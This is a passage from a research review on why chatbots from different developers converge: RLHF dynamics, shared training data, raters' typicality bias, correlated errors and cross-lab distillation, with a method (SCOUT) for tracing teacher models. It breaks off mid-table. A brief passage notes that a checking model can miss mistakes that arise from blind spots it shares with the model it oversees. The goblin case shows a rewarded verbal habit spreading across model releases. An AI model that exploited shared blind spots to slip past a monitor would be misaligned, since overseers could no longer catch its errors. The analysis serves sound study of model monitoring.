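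A perfect reward model would not solve the problem. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, assume a reward that captures people's preferences exactly, and still find that the trained model misrepresents them. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a 51% to 49% preference produces a model that always gives the majority's answer. With the penalty, the result also depends on how often the reference model gives each answer. If people split 70% to 30% between A and B, and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 1, a reference model that gives both answers equally often produces a trained model that gives A 70% of the time. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the trained model gives it 95% of the time, and if the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 21% of the time.

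Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model favours one answer so heavily that the trained model almost never gives the other, even though some people prefer it. They found conditions that could cause this in two small open models. When they sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, the reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one of them, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. They think differences in length may be responsible, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to be lower for longer answers.

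Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. In its plain form, the bonus made the smaller model write gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the bonus favoured them too. A version that applied the bonus only to text that was reasonably likely under the reference model cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. The plain version's failure counts against blaming the anchor alone, because it shows that the reference model keeps the text readable as well as passing on its biases.

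### Do repeated rounds accumulate in practice?

Developers use both kinds of anchor. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the anchor is usually the model that has learned to follow instructions, but it can also be a version from earlier in reinforcement learning. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), developers who repeat direct training on comparisons typically use the previous round's model. A bias from noisy ratings in one round therefore enters the next round's objective and can grow.

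Accepting that risk can improve performance. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared the two anchors on mathematics problems, and the model with the updated anchor did clearly better, though its solutions also lost variety rapidly. Updating the anchor every round in effect removes the penalty, as the growing factor in the first table describes. This helps if the preferences are right. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, under idealized conditions, such rounds bring the model steadily closer to the behaviour the preferences imply.

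Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested accumulation most directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran several cycles of preference optimization. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The trait could grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, but this growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

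The formula predicts this contrast. But Roe and colleagues built the preference for newer answers into the experiment instead of asking raters, so they showed that accumulation can happen, not that human ratings produce it. The model's choice of words at first became less predictable as the trait grew, so a habit can strengthen before the outputs lose variety.

In apparent contrast, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round, although some remained at the end. They repeated the whole process four times with a very small chatbot, collecting new ratings of its latest answers and retraining the reward model on them before each round. Pooling the ratings from all rounds worked best. Restarting the chatbot from its original version was safe, while runs that continued from the previous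 round's model often failed to recover from early mistakes.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because new ratings can correct only one of the two kinds of error. They will show where the reward model has mispredicted what raters like, but if raters really do like the word "intricate", new ratings will confirm that preference. This second kind of error could not arise in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, because a larger reward model replaced the raters and its judgments were correct by definition. The second kind matters more for verbal habits, and new ratings don't obviously protect against it.

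### How far post-training moves real models

Measurements on real models suggest that post-training changes a great deal in some places and very little in others. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in Meta's Llama series. It measured the spread of next-token probabilities as an effective number of choices, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same spread. Post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

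A base model's choices also narrowed sharply when the researchers began its answer with a short phrase in a chatbot's style. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model toward predictable text it could already produce. That fits the formula, which can only reweight answers the reference model can already give. It also means much of the narrowing may depend on the first few words.

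Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the probabilities at each token position before and after training, using answers to competition mathematics problems. More than 83% of positions had hardly changed in a model trained without a penalty, and more than 98% in one trained under tighter constraints. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. A few changes can still matter, since replacing a small share of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices wiped out its gains. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that optimization affects everything a model writes. It seems to act mainly where the choice of token affects the reward.

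By one measure, further training usually leaves a model much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that different models assigned to the same 10,000 texts. The typical divergence between a model and a further-trained version of it was 0.40 bits per byte of text (roughly, per character), against 0.95 between two randomly chosen models of the same type and 2.2 between models of different types.

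Those numbers don't measure whether a reader would notice a difference. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, which developers do to save memory and not to change style, moved models by 0.44. The texts also came from a fixed collection, so the measurement could miss a habit that appears only when a chatbot writes its own answers. Neither this scale nor the effective number of choices measures distance from human writing.

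### What carries over to a new generation

The pull in the five-round example accumulates only if each round starts from the previous round's model. A new generation often starts instead from a newly trained base model, with new weights, so the factor of 120 goes back to 1. The risk argument therefore needs something besides the weights to carry the pull from one generation to the next.

Developers can reuse old preference data and reward models with a new base model, but the effect doesn't accumulate by itself. It would shift each new model by the same amount, so every generation would end up with the same factor of 2.6. That would explain why a habit persists from one release to the next. For the habit to grow, the new model must already have part of it before preference optimization begins, most likely from training on text written by the previous model.

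Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed repeated rounds in which people pick their favourite outputs and a new model learns from those alone. If people choose from a very large number of candidates each round, $t$ rounds have the same effect as one round of preference optimization with $\beta = 1/t$. For the preference in the example, each round of picking and retraining would multiply the odds by only 1.1, and it would take ten such rounds to match one round of preference optimization with $\beta = 0.1$.

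In this model, variety eventually vanishes if every round uses only chosen outputs. If each round also includes a fixed share of real data, the drift stays within a limit. The second case is probably closer to how developers work, because new base models still learn from large amounts of human writing. However, Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on images and artificial data, not on text.

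Roe and colleagues ran the corresponding test with language models. When each new model learned by imitating its predecessor's answers, traits mostly faded or stayed constant. Given enough examples, one trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. When the models learned from free-form documents, which is closer to how base models learn from web text, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Imitation can apparently pass on a trait at about its existing strength. Traits might then accumulate if every generation added its own preference optimization after imitation, but Roe and colleagues tested the two steps separately.

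OpenAI has described a case in which both steps seem to have occurred. After it launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, such mentions grew by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them, even though the reward applied only to answers with them.

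Answers from such training then ended up among the example answers for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company has since removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. This is good evidence that a rewarded habit can pass from one release to the next through text. It is weaker evidence for a runaway process, because OpenAI noticed the habit, traced it and intervened, and it doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had a new base model. A subtler habit might have gone unnoticed for longer.

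### Distance from people doesn't imply similarity between models

Even if the pull accumulates, it won't necessarily make different developers' models alike. Suppose two developers start from identical models, but one developer's raters prefer a certain wording by 52.4% to 47.6% and the other's prefer the alternative by the same margin. After five accumulated rounds, each model's odds have shifted by a factor of about 120, in opposite directions, so the models' odds differ by a factor of almost 15,000. Both models may have moved away from human writing, but they have also moved away from each other. The goblins presumably made OpenAI's models less like other companies' chatbots.

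Optimization produces similarity only if the developers' rewards err in the same direction. Whether they do depends on the raters, reward models and other models that developers use as judges, and can't be inferred from Goodhart's law. The formula also allows similarity without any shared error. When two answers receive equal rewards, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model, so developers that start from similar text can end up with similar answers even if their raters have nothing in common.

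## The view that models share data and human preferences

Developers could produce similar chatbots without ever looking at each other's, because they use much of the same training text, want their products to do the same jobs, and pay raters who tend to like the same things. People who hold this view think these shared influences explain most of the resemblance, without any copying or any optimization that builds up from one generation of models to the next. If they are right, base models from different developers should already lean towards the same answers. Chatbots should also share mistakes, because a gap or an error in the common text would affect all of them.

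### What a shared body of text can do

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically how shared data can give separately trained models the same blind spot. They analyze simple programs that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. Suppose a group makes up a fraction $p$ of the population and a training sample contains $n$ people. The chance that the sample includes nobody from the group is $(1-p)^n$, or about 37% for a group of one in a thousand and a sample of a thousand. If five banks each collect their own sample, the chance that all five miss the group is $0.37^5$, or 0.7%. If all five use the same sample, the chance is still 37%, and then all five models may turn down the group's qualified applicants. Retraining with different random settings doesn't fix this kind of error, because the sample has no information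 about the group.

Language models learn from so much text that few subjects will be missing altogether. But they may still share errors about subjects that the web covers thinly or inaccurately.

Outsiders can't measure how much training text the leading developers share, but one experiment suggests that the exact overlap may matter less than it seems. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. The averaged answers closely matched how often the names occur in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained on RedPajama, since any large collection of English text probably mentions California more often than Wyoming. Two developers could therefore teach their models the same frequencies without using any of the same text.

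Models from different developers also process text in similar ways. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares models' attention, the weight that a model gives to each token in a text as it processes the rest. The agreement score averaged 0.79 for models with the same architecture from different labs, and 0.82 for models whose training differed only in its random starting point. Changing the developer therefore made little more difference than running the same training again. However, the shared architecture may account for some of the similarity, and similar attention doesn't guarantee similar answers.

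### The favourite answers of base models

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether small base models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba already tend towards particular answers. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave each one a text to continue. It opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might, and then began a metaphor. Each model completed 100 metaphors for each of five subjects. The table shows the most common comparison.

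| Subject | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models had the same favourite answer for doubt and for language. For hope, their favourites were different sources of light. For time, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 would both say "thief" about 65% of the time, while Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 would give the same answer at most 24% of the time. Base models from different developers therefore share some tendencies but not others, even on this narrow task.

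The leans were also much weaker without the chatbot-style opening. When the text began "Here is a metaphor about time", the models compared time to things as different as rubber bands and worms. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared the opening words of answers to 59 open-ended survey questions. Two answers from the same base model shared about 8% to 9% of the distinct words in their openings, while two from the same post-trained version shared 24% to 37%.

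The shared leanings may not come from human writing. Recent web text includes a lot of chatbot output, and an opening like "Sure! Happy to help" may lead a base model to imitate that output. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to settle on favourites, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text may have included more chatbot-like material. In a preliminary check, frequency in the training text didn't by itself predict the favourites.

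Fortier and colleagues then tested whether supervised fine-tuning creates such favourites or only brings them out. They trained the Llama base model on about 950 general requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors about other subjects. None of the 30 used a comparison that the researchers expected for the five test subjects, but the trained model still favoured one comparison for four of the five. In further runs, they added one metaphor for each test subject. The added comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers when it was already the model's favourite, but reached only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common. The model never learned comparisons to food, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example.

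They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a tendency but can't introduce one. That is too strong, because in their own results the model did learn the sandwich after five to seven copies of the example. Real post-training data can contain far more repetition than that. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If several developers used the same examples, their models could share a habit that none of the base models had.

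### Raters' preference for familiar text

Raters may push models further towards answers that are already common by preferring familiar and predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias, and they base the idea on well-known findings in psychology. For example, people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

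To look for a bias toward predictable text in chatbot training, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how predictable each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model, then estimated $\alpha$, the weight of this measure in the helpfulness ratings. It was 0.57 with a large Llama base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, a Chinese model. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

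Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, and the calculation didn't control for clarity or length. The estimates may therefore overstate how much raters like familiarity for its own sake.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more predictable one about 54% to 62% of the time. Most of these datasets don't rate correctness separately, so some answers may have been preferred because they were correct. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one dataset, UltraFeedback, and another mixes human and machine judgements, so the four datasets provide less evidence about human taste than their number implies.

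Still, all the datasets lean in the same direction, although their preferences come from different sources. This would be expected if raters at rival companies have similar tastes. The datasets are also public, so two developers could train their reward models on the same preferences. It isn't known how many commercial developers do this.

### How a mild shared lean becomes a strong one

The formula for preference optimization shows what typicality bias would do to a model. Suppose that the reward for an answer is its real value plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model:

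$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with $\beta$ again as the penalty's weight. The second part of the reward contributes a factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, which gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, and training raises the odds between them to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 6. If the reference model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^6$, or about 11.4, so the first answer's share rises to about 92%.

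The next table applies this to two developers who use the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but start from different base models. Both models choose between answers A and B.

| Share of answer A in the two base models | Chance that their answers match | Share of A after optimization | Chance that their answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 52% | 92% and 92% | 85% |
| 60% and 55% | 51% | 92% and 77% | 73% |
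| 60% and 45% | 49% | 92% and 23% | 27% |

If two developers' base models slightly favor the same answer, one round of optimization each can produce chatbots that usually agree, even if the developers have no contact. Shared data and optimization can therefore both contribute to the similarity, because optimization strengthens a preference that came from the shared text. But if the base models favor opposite answers, even slightly, the same training makes the chatbots disagree more.

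The most famous example of similarity is hard to reconcile with this formula. Two of the three base models that Fortier and colleagues tested were more likely to call time a thief than a river, and the formula predicts an even stronger tendency in the finished chatbots. Yet the chatbots usually called time a river. The wording of the task may explain part of the mismatch, since "time is a thief" is a stock phrase and a likely way to continue a text that breaks off after "time is".

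Raters may instead respond to what is familiar to people, which a base model's probabilities only approximate. Suppose that 60% of people would choose answer A, and that raters everywhere reward an answer according to how common it is among people. The reward then contains $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the human share, and training multiplies each model's odds by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. A base model that gave A 45% of the time would give it 86% of the time after training, and would match the first developer's chatbot 80% of the time instead of 27%.

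Shared human tastes could make models agree even if their base models didn't. They would also make the models write less like people, because both models would give the most popular answer far more than 60% of the time, although only 60% of people choose it.

The jump from 60% to 92% is unrealistic for ordinary replies, even though an $\alpha$ of 0.5 looks close to the HelpSteer estimates. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of $L$ tokens each, their estimates therefore give a power of $1+\alpha/(\beta L)$. With the lower HelpSteer estimate and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a share of 60% rises to 94% for one-token answers, but only to 63% at 20 tokens and 60.3% at 200. Long answers often differ in probability by much more than 60 to 40, so the bias could still matter for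 them.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the text they should resemble, rather than less, depending on the model and dataset.

Much of a base model's variety also seems to survive training. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a chatbot for several answers with their probabilities, instead of just one, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. This fits the idea that training strengthens existing tendencies, but it doesn't show that raters' preference for familiar text was the cause.

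Shared data and human preferences seem more likely to produce the same ideas than the same layout, because each developer can set layout through its own example answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found roughly this pattern in 18 recent models. They put each measure on a scale where 1 means answers from two models are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than answers picked at random from all prompts. Embedding similarity scored 0.91, and similarity in meaning between sentences scored 0.81. A measure of shared phrases scored 0.34, the use of headings 0.24 and the type of opening 0.12.

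Some of this contrast is inevitable, because two answers to the same question must share a subject but can use different headings. The comparison also included no human answers. But Qiu and colleagues found in two open training pipelines that similarity in meaning generally increased in the stages after supervised fine-tuning. This result is consistent with optimization strengthening tendencies that the models already shared.

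### Agreement on wrong answers

Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, because there are usually several ways to be wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

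Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture raised agreement by about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

However, models from different companies may share an origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Similar training text is very unlikely to produce such a close match, so some of the resemblance between companies may come from direct links that outsiders don't know about.

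Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that people who miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two of them would pick the same wrong option 54% of the time without any connection between them, which is not far below the 60% on HELM. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figure. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, their answer counts as a shared mistake. This may be one reason accurate models seem to share more errors.

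Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy and takes in the probabilities that models give to every option. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the chance that answers drawn from two models match, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the chance for independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly. The measure is

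$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 0.7 on a test with ten options per question. If they were independent, they would choose the same option half the time, with 0.49 coming from right answers and 0.01 from identical wrong ones. If they actually match 65% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.3.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into groups of similar accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. $\kappa$ tended to be higher among more accurate models. This worries the researchers because developers increasingly use models to check other models, and a checker will miss mistakes that come from blind spots it shares with the model it is checking.

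Evidence from forecasting looks even stronger at first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

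These correlations say very little about the models, because the same outcome enters both errors. Imagine two forecasters who pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts have nothing in common, but the outcome makes both errors negative when the event happens and positive when it doesn't. The variance of the outcomes is $1/4$ and that of each forecast is $1/12$, so the correlation between the errors is

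$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

Random guessing would therefore produce about the same correlation as Spiro found between GPT-4o and Gemini. Spiro contrasts the models' correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work reported between human forecasters. But that comparison is valid only if the earlier work measured the same kind of error on the same kind of question.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared bias. Spiro suggests overlapping web text and similar feedback from raters as possible causes, but didn't test either.

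### Why no baseline is neutral

The multiple-choice results have a related problem. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that most of the excess agreement between models can appear or disappear depending on which baseline analysts choose. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier results.

The baselines in both earlier studies don't account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, and every model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard, and every model gets 30% right. Each model's overall accuracy is 60%. According to a baseline that uses only accuracy, two independent models should both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the questions. They will actually do so on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, and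 the extra 18 points come entirely from the differences in difficulty.

To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analyzing tests. It gives model $j$ the following chance of being right on item $i$:

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, and $a_i$ is how strongly ability matters for it. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method can also account for tempting wrong options. They then checked whether two models still tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same items.

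In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied this to the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. When they treated every item as equally difficult, most models' results were strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But they were testing whether difficulty explained the rise in similarity with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues question how much excess agreement there is in the first place.

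Their second experiment shows why the correction may be too large. Nobody knows the true difficulty of each question, so the method estimates it from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question because their shared training text lacked the relevant information, the method will classify the question as hard and will not count the shared failure as excess agreement.

Jo and colleagues tested this by first analyzing only the OpenAI models on HELM, which probably share designs and data. These models showed almost no excess correlation on their own, but the correlations among them rose as the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis. Similarly, forty small programs of one type, built to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, looked independent until the researchers added other types. Dependence is therefore hardest to detect when all the available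 models are alike.

A more complicated baseline wouldn't settle the matter. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden factors makes the models look independent. Analysts therefore have to decide which factors to adjust for, and the right choice depends on what they want to know. If they want a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, they should count every shared failure, including those on hard questions. To find out whether shared data caused the failures, they need to separate out failures on questions that any model would find hard.

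Jo and colleagues think the HELM results can't show whether the models depend on each other. For Hugging Face, they conclude that some dependence is real, because the models form two clusters that seem to reflect developer and model family rather than the subjects each model is good at. This is stronger evidence that related models resemble each other than that models from unrelated developers do.

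Human answers can also serve as a baseline, although analysts still have to choose which people to compare with. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that people and models selected from the same documents. In a typical document, each person or model selected 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had 4.1 selections in common and two models had 8.7, compared with 2.8 expected by chance.

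Most of this overlap reflected where sentences appeared in the document, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected from position and length. After that, two readers had an agreement score of about 0.04, and two models released in 2026 scored 0.18. Recent models therefore agree on something besides position and length, and readers mostly don't share it. Common training data could produce this, but so could training on one another's outputs.

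## The view that developers' models copy one another

Chatbots may also resemble each other because developers train them on each other's answers. Some developers do this openly, and rivals accuse others of doing it covertly. It can also happen by accident, when people post chatbot answers on the web and a developer collects those pages as training text. If copying is widespread, two companies could choose different data and hire different raters but still produce similar chatbots, because both chatbots had learned from the same third model.

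### Copying that developers report

Several developers have described in their own papers how they trained on a competitor's answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions some of these cases. The Allen Institute used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The makers of Dream-7B, an experimental open model, used answers from both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek has published versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that it trained on answers from its own R1.

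Reuters found more examples in a review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. The Allen Institute in turn used Qwen models to train Olmo 3, so a habit could in principle have passed from OpenAI's models to Alibaba's and then to Olmo 3.

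The main attraction of copying another model is that it saves money. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay once for an American model to solve a difficult problem, then reuse the answer in training.

American developers borrow from Chinese ones too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This is a closer connection than distillation, because the new product starts with the Chinese model's weights and not just its answers.

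### Accusations and replies

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was breaking such rules to train its next models. The Taipei Times (2026) quotes the memo's phrase "ongoing efforts to free-ride" and reports that OpenAI had first complained privately soon after DeepSeek's R1 model came out. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

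Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total is far smaller than the 2.3 million examples in the Olmo 3 reasoning data. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

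Some of the alleged uses of Claude would not have made the Chinese models write like it. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would pass on Claude's preferences more directly than its phrasing. It says DeepSeek also had Claude write replies to political questions that Chinese censors would accept, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. A model trained on such replies would presumably become less like Claude on politics.

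On September 8, three US security agencies made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies accepted that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

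The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so GPT-5 could only have contributed to later versions.

China rejected the accusation the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) write that the advisory provided no evidence.

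Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitment.

Published papers show that some Chinese researchers have trained models on the output of American ones. People disagree about whether the researchers had permission, how widespread the practice is and how much it matters. One US official quoted by AsiaOne said large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

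That argument concerns how capable the models are rather than how similar they sound. Anthropic says the three companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. A model could learn from Claude how to fix software without learning to use the same metaphors. However, the US agencies include creative writing among the skills that DeepSeek copied.

### How SCOUT identifies a teacher from text

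Anthropic traced the exchanges through account records that outsiders can't inspect. Jang and colleagues developed SCOUT, a method that needs only text. The investigator gives the same prompts to the suspected student model and several candidate teacher models, then compares the grammar of their answers.

SCOUT first replaces every word with its part of speech, which removes most of the subject matter. "The old river runs slowly" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb, adverb. The program then counts every sequence of three, four or five consecutive labels. This sentence has three sequences of three, two of four and one of five. The counts for an answer form a vector, $\phi$.

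For each candidate teacher $k$, the program averages the vectors of all its answers into a profile, $\Phi_k$. All models use some patterns about equally often, and these don't help to tell them apart. SCOUT therefore drops the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, relative to the pattern's average frequency. It then measures how far the student's answer to prompt $i$ is from each profile:

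$$\delta_i(S,k) = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(S_i), \Phi_k\big)$$

The closest candidate isn't necessarily the teacher, because a candidate with a very ordinary style will be close to everyone. To correct for this, SCOUT treats the other candidates as if they were suspects too. It calculates the average distance of their answers to prompt $i$ from candidate $k$'s profile, $\mu_i(k)$, and the spread of those distances over all prompts, $\sigma(k)$. With $N$ prompts, the student's calibrated score is

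$$Z(S,k) = \frac{1}{\sigma(k)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\delta_i(S,k) - \mu_i(k)\big]$$

An invented example shows what the correction does.

| Candidate | Student's average distance | Other candidates' average distance | Spread | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −3.0 |

The student is closer to A than to B, but so are the other candidates. The student is much closer to B than the other candidates are, so SCOUT picks B. The program can also return no teacher if the two lowest scores are too close together.

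Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Other groups had trained two of these models further and published twelve descendants. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new answers from R1. The table shows how many descendants each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts.

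| Method | Maths: OpenMathInstruct | Maths: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
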